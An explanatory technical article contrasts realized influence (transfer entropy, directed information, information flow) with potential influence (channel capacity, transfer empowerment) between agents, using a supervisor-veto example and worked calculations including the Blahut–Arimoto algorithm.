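# Potential and realized influence of one agent over another

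## The question and the information theory it needs

One agent influences another when its actions affect what the other does afterwards. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides two measures of this influence. Both depend on the agents' policies, which are their rules for choosing actions. *Realized influence* is the information that one agent's actions carry into the other's future under the policies both now follow. *Potential influence* is the most information those actions could carry if the first agent could follow any policy in a stated class. Both are measured in bits, and they can differ greatly for the same two agents.

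Suppose a supervisor, A, oversees an agent, B. In each round A either stays silent or issues a veto, and B then either proceeds or halts. A vetoes at random with probability 1%, independently in each round. When A is silent, B always proceeds. When A vetoes, B always halts in the first version of the example and halts 90% of the time in the second.

A's influence over B can mean the influence A uses or the influence A could use. Under full obedience, a record of 1,000 rounds will contain about ten vetoes, each followed by a halt, and 990 rounds in which B carried on as it would have without a supervisor. By the first measure, A has very little influence. But a veto would have stopped B in each of those 990 rounds, so by the second measure A has complete control over B.

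Either answer can change without the other. If A cuts its veto rate from 1% to zero, it no longer uses any influence, but a veto would still have the same effect. If B is then replaced with a deaf agent that proceeds whatever A does, the record stays the same, but A can no longer stop anything. A record of silent rounds therefore can't determine whether A has latent power, which is the ability to affect another agent, whether or not that ability is used.

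### Entropy and mutual information

A policy is a table of probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, the chance of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state describes the situation, including everything that affects what happens next. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general definition, in which an agent's action probabilities can depend on its entire history of interaction with its environment. In the veto example, every round looks the same to A, so its whole policy is $\pi_A(\text{veto}) = 0.01$. B's state is A's action, so B's policy is $\pi_B(\text{halt} \mid \text{veto}) = 1$ or $0.9$, and $\pi_B(\text{halt} \mid \text{silence}) = 0$.

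*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome known in advance has zero. The entropy of A's action is $0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145$, or about 0.081 bits per round. A veto is very surprising, at 6.64 bits, but A vetoes in only 1% of rounds, so the average is small.

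*Conditional entropy*, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose B obeys A's vetoes 90% of the time. If A is silent, there is no uncertainty about what B will do. After a veto, B halts with probability 0.9 and proceeds with probability 0.1, so 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain.

*Mutual information* is the drop from the one to the other, the amount that knowing $X$ removes from the uncertainty about $Y$:

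$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

If A is a busier supervisor who vetoes in 20% of rounds, and B still obeys 90% of vetoes, B halts in 18% of rounds and the entropy of its behaviour is 0.680 bits. Knowing A's action reduces that entropy to $0.2 \times 0.469 = 0.094$ bits, so the mutual information is 0.586 bits per round. Knowing B's behaviour reduces the uncertainty about A's action by the same 0.586 bits. Because mutual information is symmetric, it cannot on its own show which of two associated variables drives the other.

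*Conditional mutual information* is the same quantity with some third thing, $Z$, already known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z).$$

Conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. Suppose A and B share a code that is set at random each day to plain or reversed, with equal probability. On plain days B halts if A vetoes and proceeds if A is silent, and on reversed days B does the opposite. To an outsider who doesn't know the code, B halts half the time whatever A does, so the mutual information between their actions is zero. Once the code is known, A's action determines B's, and if A vetoes in half the rounds, the conditional mutual information is one bit. Transfer entropy, the usual measure of realized influence, is a conditional mutual information in which $Z$ is B's own past.

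### Channels, capacity and empowerment

A *channel* is the table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ that gives the chance of each outcome for each possible input. For the two versions of the veto example it looks like this:

| A's action | B proceeds | B halts |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (both versions) | 1 | 0 |
| Veto, full obedience | 0 | 1 |
| Veto, 90% obedience | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table doesn't include A's veto rate. The channel specifies what follows from each action, but not how often A takes it. Shannon (1948) separates the two in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. One of his examples is a teletype with 32 symbols of equal length. Each symbol represents five bits, so a machine that sends $n$ symbols a second has a capacity of $5n$ bits a second. Whether the traffic reaches that rate depends on the source. If the operator only ever presses one key, the line carries no information,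 although its capacity is still $5n$ bits a second.

For a noisy channel, *capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Mutual information depends on both the channel and how the sender uses it. Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all the ways the sender could use the channel, so it depends only on the channel. Suppose B proceeds on 25% of A's vetoes and halts on 25% of A's silences. In the doctoral thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) calculates that this channel has a capacity of about 0.19 bits, which A reaches by vetoing in half of all rounds. If A never vetoes, the mutual information falls to zero, but the capacity is still 0.19 bits.

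*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats the maximizing policy as a way to score a situation, without implying that anyone will behave that way. The policy shouldn't be taken as advice either, since a supervisor who halted the work at random every other round would do the job very badly. Bits also need careful interpretation. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a bit that decides whether B sends an email counts the same as a bit that decides whether B launches a rocket.

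Capacity also depends on what counts as part of the state. In the earlier example of the code that changes from day to day, the channel from A to B is noiseless every day for anyone who knows the code. Averaging the plain and reversed days into one table makes every entry one half, so the averaged channel has zero capacity. More generally, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state in their survey *Empowerment* that capacity computed for each state and then averaged is never less than the capacity of the averaged channel, and can be positive when the latter is zero.

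Empowerment is the best-known use of capacity as a measure of what an agent can do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's next $n$ actions to its own sensor reading at the end of them:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n}).$$

An agent on an open grid senses its position and can step in any of four directions or stay put. It can reach five cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits, even if it never moves.

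Klyubin and colleagues remarked that what an agent could do in principle is generally different from the change it actually makes. Building on this, Capdepuy distinguished potential information flow, the most an agent could send with any controller, from the actual flow it sends with the controller it has. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) find that later work sometimes conflates the two, and they separate "potential" empowerment from "effective" empowerment, the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves. They use a mountain as an illustration. Potential empowerment is highest at the summit, where many trails are available, while effective empowerment comes from going down them in different directions. All these definitions concern one agent and its own future. Transfer empowerment is the two-agent version, a capacity from A's actions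 to what B later senses, does or becomes.

### Observing an action and setting it

So far we have stipulated the entries in the channel table. For a real pair of agents, we could estimate them by observing the rounds in which A vetoed and counting how often B halted, but these estimates can be badly wrong.

Suppose an alarm sounds at random in 1% of rounds. Whenever it sounds, A vetoes and B halts, but B is responding only to the alarm and ignores A. The record of their actions is the same as if B obeyed A fully, with vetoes in 1% of rounds, a halt after every veto and no other halts. Any statistic computed from the two agents' actions, including mutual information, is therefore the same in both cases, even though A can stop B at will only in the obedient case. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give a version with a fair coin as the alarm, in which two variables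 that merely copy a common source share one bit of mutual information although no information flows from either to the other.

The remedy is to intervene, which means setting A's action independently of its usual causes and then observing what B does. Judea Pearl's causal notation marks the variable that was set with a hat. $p(y \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability of $y$ after someone has set $X$ to $x$, while $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases in which $x$ happened to occur. In the alarm example, $p(\text{halt} \mid \text{veto})$ is 1, but $p(\text{halt} \mid \widehat{\text{veto}})$ is 0.01, the rate at which the alarm sounds. The probability of a halt would also be 0.01 if A were forced to stay silent.

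If the alarm is recorded, conditioning on it would also expose the false connection. Abel and colleagues condition on the past partly because this removes possible confounders, the common causes that make unrelated things move together. But conditioning can also hide real influence. If A still vetoes exactly when the alarm sounds, but B now ignores the alarm and obeys only A, then the alarm fully determines A's action. Once the alarm is known, A's action can't improve a prediction of B's, so the conditional mutual information is zero even though only A's veto ever stops B. Ay and Polani construct a case of this kind in which the conditional mutual information is zero while the causal flow is one bit. Both errors matter for realized influence, which researchers usually estimate from observation.

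Measuring potential influence requires intervention, because intervention gives a definite answer even about actions that an agent never takes. If A never vetoes, the observed frequency of halts among vetoes is zero divided by zero. The interventional probability is still 1, or 0.9, because it depends on how B works and not on what has happened. Klyubin and colleagues describe mutual information as acausal and capacity as causal, because finding a capacity presupposes complete control over the input. Passive data can replace an experiment only under certain conditions. Salge and colleagues require that the action and the outcome have no common cause, and that the outcome not influence the action. The veto example meets both conditions by construction, because A's vetoes are random draws from a source that nothing else shares, so observing A's action and setting it give the same table.

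Even with the right table, we still have to choose how often to set each action. Capdepuy lists three options. Setting all actions equally often is simple but rather arbitrary. Setting them as often as A takes them gives the causal flow at A's present frequencies, and choosing the frequencies that maximize the flow gives the capacity. The last two differ only in the input distribution, so the gap between them is due entirely to how A behaves.

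That clean separation depends on B's holding still. In the veto example the channel simply is B's policy: the numbers in the table are B's own probabilities of halting and proceeding. Where the outcome of interest is a later state of the world, B's policy enters the channel less visibly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, whose two agents are a person and a robot that act at the same moment, fix the robot's policy and average over its actions, which leaves a single table from the person's actions to the next state. In the letters used here,

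$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_B(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $a$ is A's action, $b$ is B's and $s'$ is the next state. Fixing $\pi_B$ is a real assumption. An agent that has met one veto in a hundred rounds may well stop listening when it starts to meet one in two, and a capacity computed from its old habits would then overstate what A can do. B's policy nevertheless stays fixed in what follows, until its own part in making the channel comes up for examination.

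## Influence measured under current policies

### Transfer entropy

Rounds in the veto example are independent of one another, so the mutual information between A's action and B's response is enough to measure how much influence A uses. Most pairs of agents have a history. B tends to go on doing what it has been doing, and A may be reacting to B, so A's past can share a lot of information with B's next state even if A did nothing to bring that state about. In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy as a way to take out this overlap:

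$$T_{A\to B} = I(B_{t+1};\, A_t^{(l)} \mid B_t^{(k)}) = H(B_{t+1} \mid B_t^{(k)}) - H(B_{t+1} \mid B_t^{(k)}, A_t^{(l)}).$$

Here $B_{t+1}$ is B's next state, $B_t^{(k)}$ is B's last $k$ states, and $A_t^{(l)}$ is A's last $l$ actions. The first entropy is the uncertainty about B's next state for someone who has followed only B, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who has followed both agents. Transfer entropy is the difference, the amount by which A's past improves the forecast. In data compression, it is also the number of extra bits per step that someone would need to store B's record if they wrongly assumed that A made no difference to it.

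The user chooses the two history lengths. Schreiber suggests setting $l$ to $k$ or to 1, and usually prefers 1 because it takes less computation. A short $k$ is riskier, because if A's actions reflect something in B's older past that helps predict B's future, that information will look like a transfer from A.

Conditioning on B's past can lower or raise the figure. Schreiber tested the measure on simulated chains of sites in which each site drives only the next one. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a regular alternation. Neighbouring sites then shared one bit of mutual information, even with a time delay between them, but the transfer entropy was zero because each site's next value already followed from its own last value. In a different chain, the delayed mutual information was zero while the transfer entropy was positive. The daily code had the same effect, and B's own state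 can serve as the code. If B switches between running and halted whenever A signals, and A signals in 1% of rounds, the transfer entropy is 0.081 bits, although the signal alone doesn't reveal B's next state.

### The veto example in numbers

In each round of the veto example, A's action $A_t$ is already in the past when B makes its response $B_{t+1}$. B's earlier behaviour does not help predict that response, so the transfer entropy is the entropy of the response minus the entropy that remains once A's action is known.

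| A's and B's policies | Entropy of B's response | Remaining once A's action is known | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% vetoes, full obedience | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 1% vetoes, 90% obedience | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.069 |
| No vetoes, either kind of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These averages, in bits per round, combine very uneven contributions from individual rounds. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2010) uses a local version of transfer entropy, which compares the probability of what B did with and without knowledge of A's action. With 90% obedience, a veto that B heeds (0.9% of rounds) contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.009)$, or 6.64 bits, and a silent round (99%) contributes 0.013 bits. A veto that B ignores (0.1%) contributes −3.31 bits, because knowing about the veto would have made a forecast of B's action worse. The weighted average is 0.069 bits,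 most of which comes from the vetoes that B heeds.

The total can never exceed the entropy of A's actions. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write transfer entropy as a reduction in uncertainty about A. For $l = 1$,

$$T_{A\to B} = H(A_t \mid B_t^{(k)}) - H(A_t \mid B_t^{(k)}, B_{t+1}) \le H(A_t \mid B_t^{(k)}) \le H(A_t).$$

The information that B's response reveals about A's action can't exceed the entropy of that action. For a longer stretch of A's past, the ceiling is the entropy of the whole stretch. A fully obedient B reaches the ceiling, since its behaviour shows exactly what A did. With 90% obedience, the figure falls about 0.011 bits short, because when B proceeds, it may be ignoring a veto.

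The measured influence of a supervisor who vetoes independently in 1% of rounds can't exceed 0.081 bits per round, however obedient B is and however much depends on the veto. For one veto in a thousand rounds, the limit is 0.011 bits. If the supervisor's presence alone deters B from actions the supervisor would veto, vetoes become rarer and the measured influence falls.

### Directed information

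The information theorist James Massey defined a closely related quantity, directed information, in 1990. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who worked on two-way communication in the 1960s and applied the theory to the recorded actions of two monkeys. Marko distinguished two patterns. In the "dictator" pattern, one animal behaves less predictably and transmits more information to the other. In the "hero" pattern, the two are about equally unpredictable, but one influences the other more.

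Massey's definition is

$$I(A^n \to B^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i;\, B_i \mid B^{i-1}),$$

where $A^i$ stands for A's first $i$ actions and $B^{i-1}$ for everything B did before step $i$. If we replaced $A^i$ with A's whole record $A^n$, the sum would be the ordinary mutual information between the two records. That would count actions A took after seeing $B_i$, which may carry information about $B_i$ only because A was responding to it.

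Suppose B ignores A and tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to halt. A is silent in the first round and afterwards vetoes exactly when B halted in the round before. Over 1,000 rounds the two records share 999 bits of mutual information. The directed information from A to B is zero, and all 999 bits run from B to A. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, set out the general rule, which Massey and others had established:

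$$I(A^n; B^n) = I(A^n \to B^n) + I(B^{n-1} \to A^n).$$

Massey needed this separation for communication channels with feedback, in which the sender sees what has arrived and adjusts the next message. It also suits other systems that take their own output as input. For example, *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) uses directed information for language models, treating the model as a channel with feedback.

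Tsur and colleagues recount that the directed information per round is the increase in the growth rate of a gambler's wealth from seeing the side information before each bet. If B is fully obedient, a gambler who bets optimally on whether B will halt increases this growth rate by 0.081 bits per round by seeing A's action first. The gambler's wealth therefore grows by an extra factor of $2^{0.081}$, or about 1.058, per round.

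Directed information includes A's action at the same step as B's and sums over the whole record. Transfer entropy uses only A's earlier actions, usually with shortened histories, and gives a value per step. For processes whose statistics don't change over time, Amblard and Michel show that directed information per step equals transfer entropy with full histories plus a term for dependence within the step. That term is the same in both directions, so *Transfer Entropy and Directed Information in Gaussian diffusion processes* (2016) drops it as less faithful to the idea of directional dependence.

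In the veto example, this choice can determine whether transfer entropy detects A's influence. Suppose the log gives A's action and B's response the same round number. Earlier vetoes carry no information about the present round, so transfer entropy computed from the log is zero, while directed information is 0.081 bits per round. The dependence within the round is A's influence because A moves first. If A and B had moved simultaneously, the dependence would have to come from another source. The analyst therefore needs to know the order of moves, which round numbers alone don't give. Numbering B's response as $B_{t+1}$, as above, makes the two measures agree.

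### The strict rule-enforcer

So far A's vetoes have been random. A real supervisor is more likely to follow a rule, and a perfectly consistent rule reduces the transfer entropy to zero.

Let B be in either a safe or a risky state. If A is silent, a safe B becomes risky with probability 20%, and a risky B stays risky. If A vetoes, B's next state is always safe. Suppose A vetoes exactly when B's last state was risky. B then spends one sixth of its time in the risky state and never stays there for two steps in a row. Without A's vetoes, B would eventually become risky and stay risky forever.

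A's action is now a function of B's last state, so knowing B's past is enough to know A's action. In the bound above, $H(A_t \mid B_t^{(k)})$ is therefore zero, and so is the transfer entropy. B's record looks like that of an agent that habitually leaves the risky state as soon as it enters it, and nothing in the record shows that this habit depends on A.

In this example, A vetoes in one round out of six, so its actions have an entropy of 0.650 bits, but B's past accounts for all of that variation. Given A's own earlier actions, the uncertainty about its next action is 0.602 bits per round. B's latest state removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer from B to A is large. On these figures, B appears to lead and A to follow, although A decides whether B ever gets out of the risky state.

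If A becomes careless and randomly misses one risky state in ten, B spends slightly more time at risk, about 18% of rounds. In those rounds, A may or may not veto, and its choice determines what happens next, so the transfer entropy rises from zero to 0.085 bits. The measure increases as the supervision gets worse, reaching 0.286 bits if A tosses a coin to decide whether to veto each time B is in the risky state.

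Transfer entropy therefore measures the variation in A's actions that B's past doesn't predict and that helps predict what B does next. This is useful, particularly to a forecaster, but it isn't the same as control. A can control B completely through a rule and have a transfer entropy of zero, while a less effective, erratic supervisor can have a higher one.

### Information flow under intervention

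Ay and Polani replace observed probabilities with interventional ones. Their *information flow* from A to B, while holding some other variables $S$ at imposed values, is

$$I(A \to B \mid \hat S) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} p(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{b} p(b \mid \hat a, \hat s) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid \hat a, \hat s)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid \hat s)\, p(b \mid \hat a', \hat s)}.$$

This measure has the form of a conditional mutual information, with hats again marking imposed values. The paper compares it to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes.

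In one example, two units, each in state 0 or 1, start in opposite states and copy each other at every step. Each unit's record alternates between 0 and 1, so its past predicts its future perfectly and the transfer entropy is zero. If we set the first unit's present state by hand, the second is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the first will copy it at the next step, so the information flow from the second unit to the first is one bit. If each unit instead flips its own state and ignores the other, the record and the transfer entropy are the same, but the information flow is zero.

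Ay and Polani's measure also depends on how B would respond to combinations of events that never occur. In another of their examples, a random source sends the same bit to two intermediaries, X and Y, and a receiver copies X. When an intervention holds Y fixed, one bit flows from X to the receiver. If the receiver instead copies X only when X and Y agree, and otherwise tosses a coin, the flow is 0.31 bits. X and Y always agree in normal operation, so observing normal operation cannot distinguish the two receivers.

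Whether information flow detects the strict rule-enforcer's control depends on what the experimenter imposes besides A's action. If the experimenter imposes nothing else, and sets A's action without regard to B's state at A's usual rate of one veto in six, the flow is 0.087 bits. To isolate A's direct effect, the experimenter would also impose B's last state, and A would react to that state as its rule requires. The formula weights each action by $p(a \mid \hat s)$, the probability that A takes it in the imposed state, which for the enforcer is always 0 or 1. The flow is then zero because A's action doesn't vary once the state is fixed.

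Their separate yes-or-no criterion, *causal independence*, does detect A's control over B. B is causally independent of A only if setting A's action makes no difference to B in any situation, even for actions that A never takes. In the risky state, silence would leave B at risk and a veto would rescue it, so B is not causally independent of A. The flow in bits misses this control because it uses interventions to determine what each action would do, but weights those actions according to A's current policy. Giving weight to an action that the policy rules out means departing from that policy, and so measuring potential rather than realized influence.

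Lizier and Prokopenko argue that researchers had often confused transfer entropy with information flow. Transfer entropy measures *predictive transfer*, or how much knowing the source helps predict the destination, while information flow measures *causal effect*, or how much changing the source would change the destination.

They compared transfer entropy and information flow on a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update at every step based on their own state and those of their two neighbours. They used rule 54, which produces a repeating background crossed by moving disturbances called gliders. They ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps and measured the influence of each cell on the one to its right, conditioning on the last 16 states of the destination. Transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they also conditioned on the destination's other neighbour. Information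 flow was 0.523 bits.

The background explains much of the gap. Cells there repeat a pattern up to four steps long, so their own pasts predict them and transfer entropy is almost zero. But a cell with only two states couldn't keep up a four-step cycle by itself. Its neighbours sustain the cycle, and the information flow in the background is about as strong as in the gliders. Much like B under the strict enforcer, a background cell is influenced so dependably from outside that the influence looks like the cell's own regularity.

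When Lizier and Prokopenko cut the history to a single step, keeping only the past state that enters the update rule, the transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour rose to 0.521 bits, almost equal to the information flow. They give three conditions under which the two averages are equal: the history contains exactly the past states of the destination that affect its next state, every combination of the source and the other causes occurs, and the source has the same probabilities whether the other causes are observed or imposed. This result is useful when experiments are impossible, but shortening the history doesn't solve the problem in the rule-enforcer case. B's last state must stay in the history because it affects B's next state, and it also determines A's action.

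### Learning agents and conversations

Both measures assume that the agents' policies stay the same while the data accumulate, which is not true of agents in training. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) took agents that had learned two games by trial and error and paired up agents from separate runs. The paired agents had never interacted, so neither had any influence on the other. A standard significance test still detected transfer entropy in 100% of the 2,000 pairs from one game and 99.95% of the 2,000 pairs from the other.

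The agents try actions at random at first and settle down as they learn. A's action therefore indicates how far training has progressed, which helps predict what B is doing. The test assesses significance by shuffling A's actions and recomputing the transfer entropy. Shuffling across the whole run removes the information about training progress, so the unshuffled data always stand out. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time preserves the trend, and it reduced the false alarm rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. Discarding the early part of training reduced the rate to 3.05% in one game but left it at 11.8% in the other. The block method doesn't fully solve the problem, since it still gave 9.8% in a version of the first game with four learners.

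Conversation is difficult for a different reason: B's next "state" is a sentence, and the number of possible sentences is enormous. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) use a language model as the forecaster. The model assigns a probability to what one speaker says next, first given the whole conversation so far and then with the other speaker's earlier messages masked. The average difference in log probability, which they call *semantic transfer entropy*, is measured in bits per token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

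In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the transfer from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in the other direction. The transfer from the persuader was larger in 98% of the conversations, which fits the roles the speakers had been given.

The 1.70 bits may not measure persuasion. Several persuasive strategies were associated with lower values, especially personal stories, for which transfer was about half a standard deviation lower. Goodall and colleagues suggest that a story does little to help predict the listener's next remark, but caution that it may still be persuasive. A direct question may largely determine the topic of the reply without changing anyone's mind. The same paper examines 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change.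 Therapists had less measured influence over what clients said next in the high-quality sessions. Transfer from therapist to client averaged 0.76 bits per token in those 110 sessions and 1.62 in the 23 low-quality ones.

The masking changes only what the forecasting model can use; the persuadee had read every message. Semantic transfer entropy therefore measures prediction rather than the effect of an intervention, and a shared topic or script that the model can't infer from the rest of the conversation could raise it.

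When the listener is a language model, a researcher can intervene on it directly. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) does this in groups of language-model agents by deleting a peer's message, or blocking the listener's attention to it, and measuring how much the listener's decision shifts. It also tests replacing the message with the peer's internal state, written directly into the listener's computation. Across three pairs of models, this reproduced at most about 11% of the message's effect.

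## Influence maximized over policies

Transfer entropy, directed information and information flow weight A's actions by how often A takes them, so a supervisor who never vetoes scores zero on all three. Potential influence instead uses the weights that make A's actions carry the most information.

### Transfer empowerment

The usual measure of potential influence between two agents is *transfer empowerment*. For a given state $s$,

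$$\mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}(s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} I(A_t;\, Y_{t+1} \mid s),$$

where $Y_{t+1}$ is what B senses, does or becomes one step later, and $\omega$ is any distribution over A's actions in that state. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, call $\omega$ a hypothetical policy, because A need never act on it.

In the veto example, transfer empowerment is 1 bit per round with full obedience and about 0.763 bits with 90% obedience, regardless of how often A vetoes, even if it never does. At a veto rate of 1%, transfer entropy was 0.081 bits with full obedience and 0.069 bits with 90% obedience.

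As Capdepuy stresses, a capacity is a potential quantity, so it depends on whatever limits every controller the agent could have, such as its body and the information available to it, and not on the controller it actually has. A's transfer empowerment falls to zero if someone disconnects its veto button, but does not change if A merely resolves never to press it.

The strict rule-enforcer, who vetoes exactly when B is in the risky state, had a transfer entropy of zero because B's past determined A's action. But in the risky state, silence leaves B at risk and a veto makes it safe, so transfer empowerment is one bit. In the safe state, a veto keeps B safe and silence puts it at risk only 20% of the time. The two actions usually have the same result, so transfer empowerment is only 0.114 bits.

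A single figure for the pair requires averaging the capacity over states. The capacity in each state does not depend on A's policy, but the average does, because A's policy affects how often each state occurs. Under strict enforcement, B spends one sixth of its time at risk, and the average is 0.261 bits. If A stopped vetoing, B would soon be at risk permanently, and the average would rise to 1 bit.

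### Sensors, actions and states

Researchers disagree about which of B's variables should be the output. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) uses B's sensors. In its simulations, a human and a robot share a floor, and the robot senses its own position. In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the human comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment from human to robot is slightly higher in a ring around the human, because a robot there will stop or keep moving depending on whether the human steps forward or back. In another simulation, the robot mirrors the human's movements whenever it can see the human, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot can do so and is still running.

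The shutdown changes the robot's situation without any decision by the robot, whereas the mirroring happens only if the robot perceives the human and chooses to copy them. A capacity measured from the human to the robot's sensors includes both kinds of influence.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) also measures influence on the other agent's sensors. It uses transfer empowerment to keep a hostile computer-controlled character in contact with the player of a dungeon game. The channel's input is the character's next three actions, and its output is the player's sensor reading afterwards, which covers the player's position, orientation and health and whatever lies within three cells. The character models the player as choosing moves uniformly at random, so the modelled player never reacts to what it sees. The calculation therefore includes only influence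 through the game world, such as when the character blocks the player's way.

van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, use B's next action as the output, and their 2022 paper does the same. An effect on B's next action has to pass through B's senses and B's policy, so this version is high only when B notices what A does and responds to it reliably. That suited their purpose, which was to train partners who react to each other; agents rewarded for it scored higher on several cooperative tasks. The 2020 paper also proposes *joint empowerment*, the capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state. It is cheaper to compute in large groups, where the number of pairs grows quadratically, but it doesn't separate A's influence over B from anyone else's.

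The choice of output matters even in the veto example. If a record shows that B proceeds after some vetoes, B may never have received them, or it may have received them and proceeded anyway.

| What happens to A's vetoes | Capacity to B's sensors | Capacity to B's action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% never reach B, which obeys the rest | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| All reach B, which ignores 10% | 1 | 0.763 |
| All reach B, which ignores every one | 1 | 0 |

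If A can affect B's action only through what B senses, the capacity to the action can't exceed the capacity to the sensors, because processing a signal never adds information about its source. The difference between the two columns is the part of A's potential influence that is lost through B's policy. The capacity to the action is the relevant measure for a supervisor who needs B to halt. If A could also cut B's power, it would be better to use B's later physical state as the output, since A could then stop B without B's cooperation.

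### Computing the maximum

The calculation is easy when each of A's actions has exactly one outcome. No uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know the action, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, which A can always arrange. As Salge and colleagues show for empowerment, the capacity is then

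$$C = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable outcomes}).$$

A fully obedient B has two possible responses, so A's capacity is 1 bit. A dispatcher who can send B to any of eight depots has a capacity of 3 bits, even if the instructions can be phrased in 500 ways, because phrasings that send B to the same depot count as one.

With noise, different actions can lead to the same outcome with different probabilities, and the best distribution over actions is no longer obvious. The standard method for finding it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It works as follows:

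1. Start with a distribution $p_0(a)$ that gives every action some probability, usually the same for all.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is under the current distribution: $p_k(y) = \sum_a p_k(a)\,p(y \mid a)$.
3. Score each action by how much its outcomes differ from that overall mix: $d_k(a) = \sum_y p(y \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid a)}{p_k(y)}$.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
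5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, $\sum_a p_k(a)\,d_k(a)$, stops rising.

The average score in step 5 is the mutual information under the current distribution. Each round of the algorithm therefore moves probability towards the actions that say most about themselves through their effects. For the B that obeys 90% of vetoes, it runs like this:

| Updates so far | Probability of a veto | Score of silence | Score of a veto | Mutual information |
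|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.654 | 0.7583 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.780 | 0.743 | 0.7627 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.766 | 0.759 | 0.7628 |

The scores converge on the capacity of 0.763 bits, which A would reach by vetoing in 45.6% of rounds. A would stay silent slightly more often than it vetoed because B always proceeds after silence but only usually halts after a veto.

The table also shows how far off the answer could be. The mutual information of any distribution is a lower bound on the capacity, and the highest score of any single action is an upper bound, so after two updates the capacity lies between 0.7628 and 0.766. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a gap of this kind to certify the result's accuracy, running the algorithm until the gap is below $10^{-8}$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

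A's real veto rate doesn't affect the result, as long as it isn't zero. If we start the algorithm from a 1% veto rate, a veto scores 5.65 bits because it is so rare and informative, and a single update raises its probability to 33%. But each update multiplies the current probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero, as Salge and colleagues warn. An analyst who started from a policy of never vetoing would get a capacity of zero, however obedient B was.

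For this particular kind of channel, in which B always proceeds after silence and halts after a veto with probability $h$, there is also a formula:

$$C(h) = \log_2\!\left(1 + h\,(1-h)^{(1-h)/h}\right).$$

Capacity falls faster than obedience. If B obeys half of all vetoes, A's capacity is 0.322 bits, less than a third of its capacity when B obeys every veto.

Actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a push, need a further condition. If there were no noise, every slightly different force would have a distinguishable effect and the capacity would be unlimited. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, therefore assume a noisy sensor and cap the total variance of an agent's actions. In one dimension, if a push of variance $P$ reaches B multiplied by $f$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the capacity is

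$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{f^2 P}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which gives 1 bit when the effect of the push has three times the variance of the noise, and 2 bits when it has fifteen times. The cap on $P$ is part of the stated class of policies, and a more generous cap means more potential influence. Shah and colleagues compute each agent's influence over its own future, with the other agents as noise, and leave influence over others to later work. Their model already contains what that would take, since it includes the effect of every agent's actions on every other agent's state.

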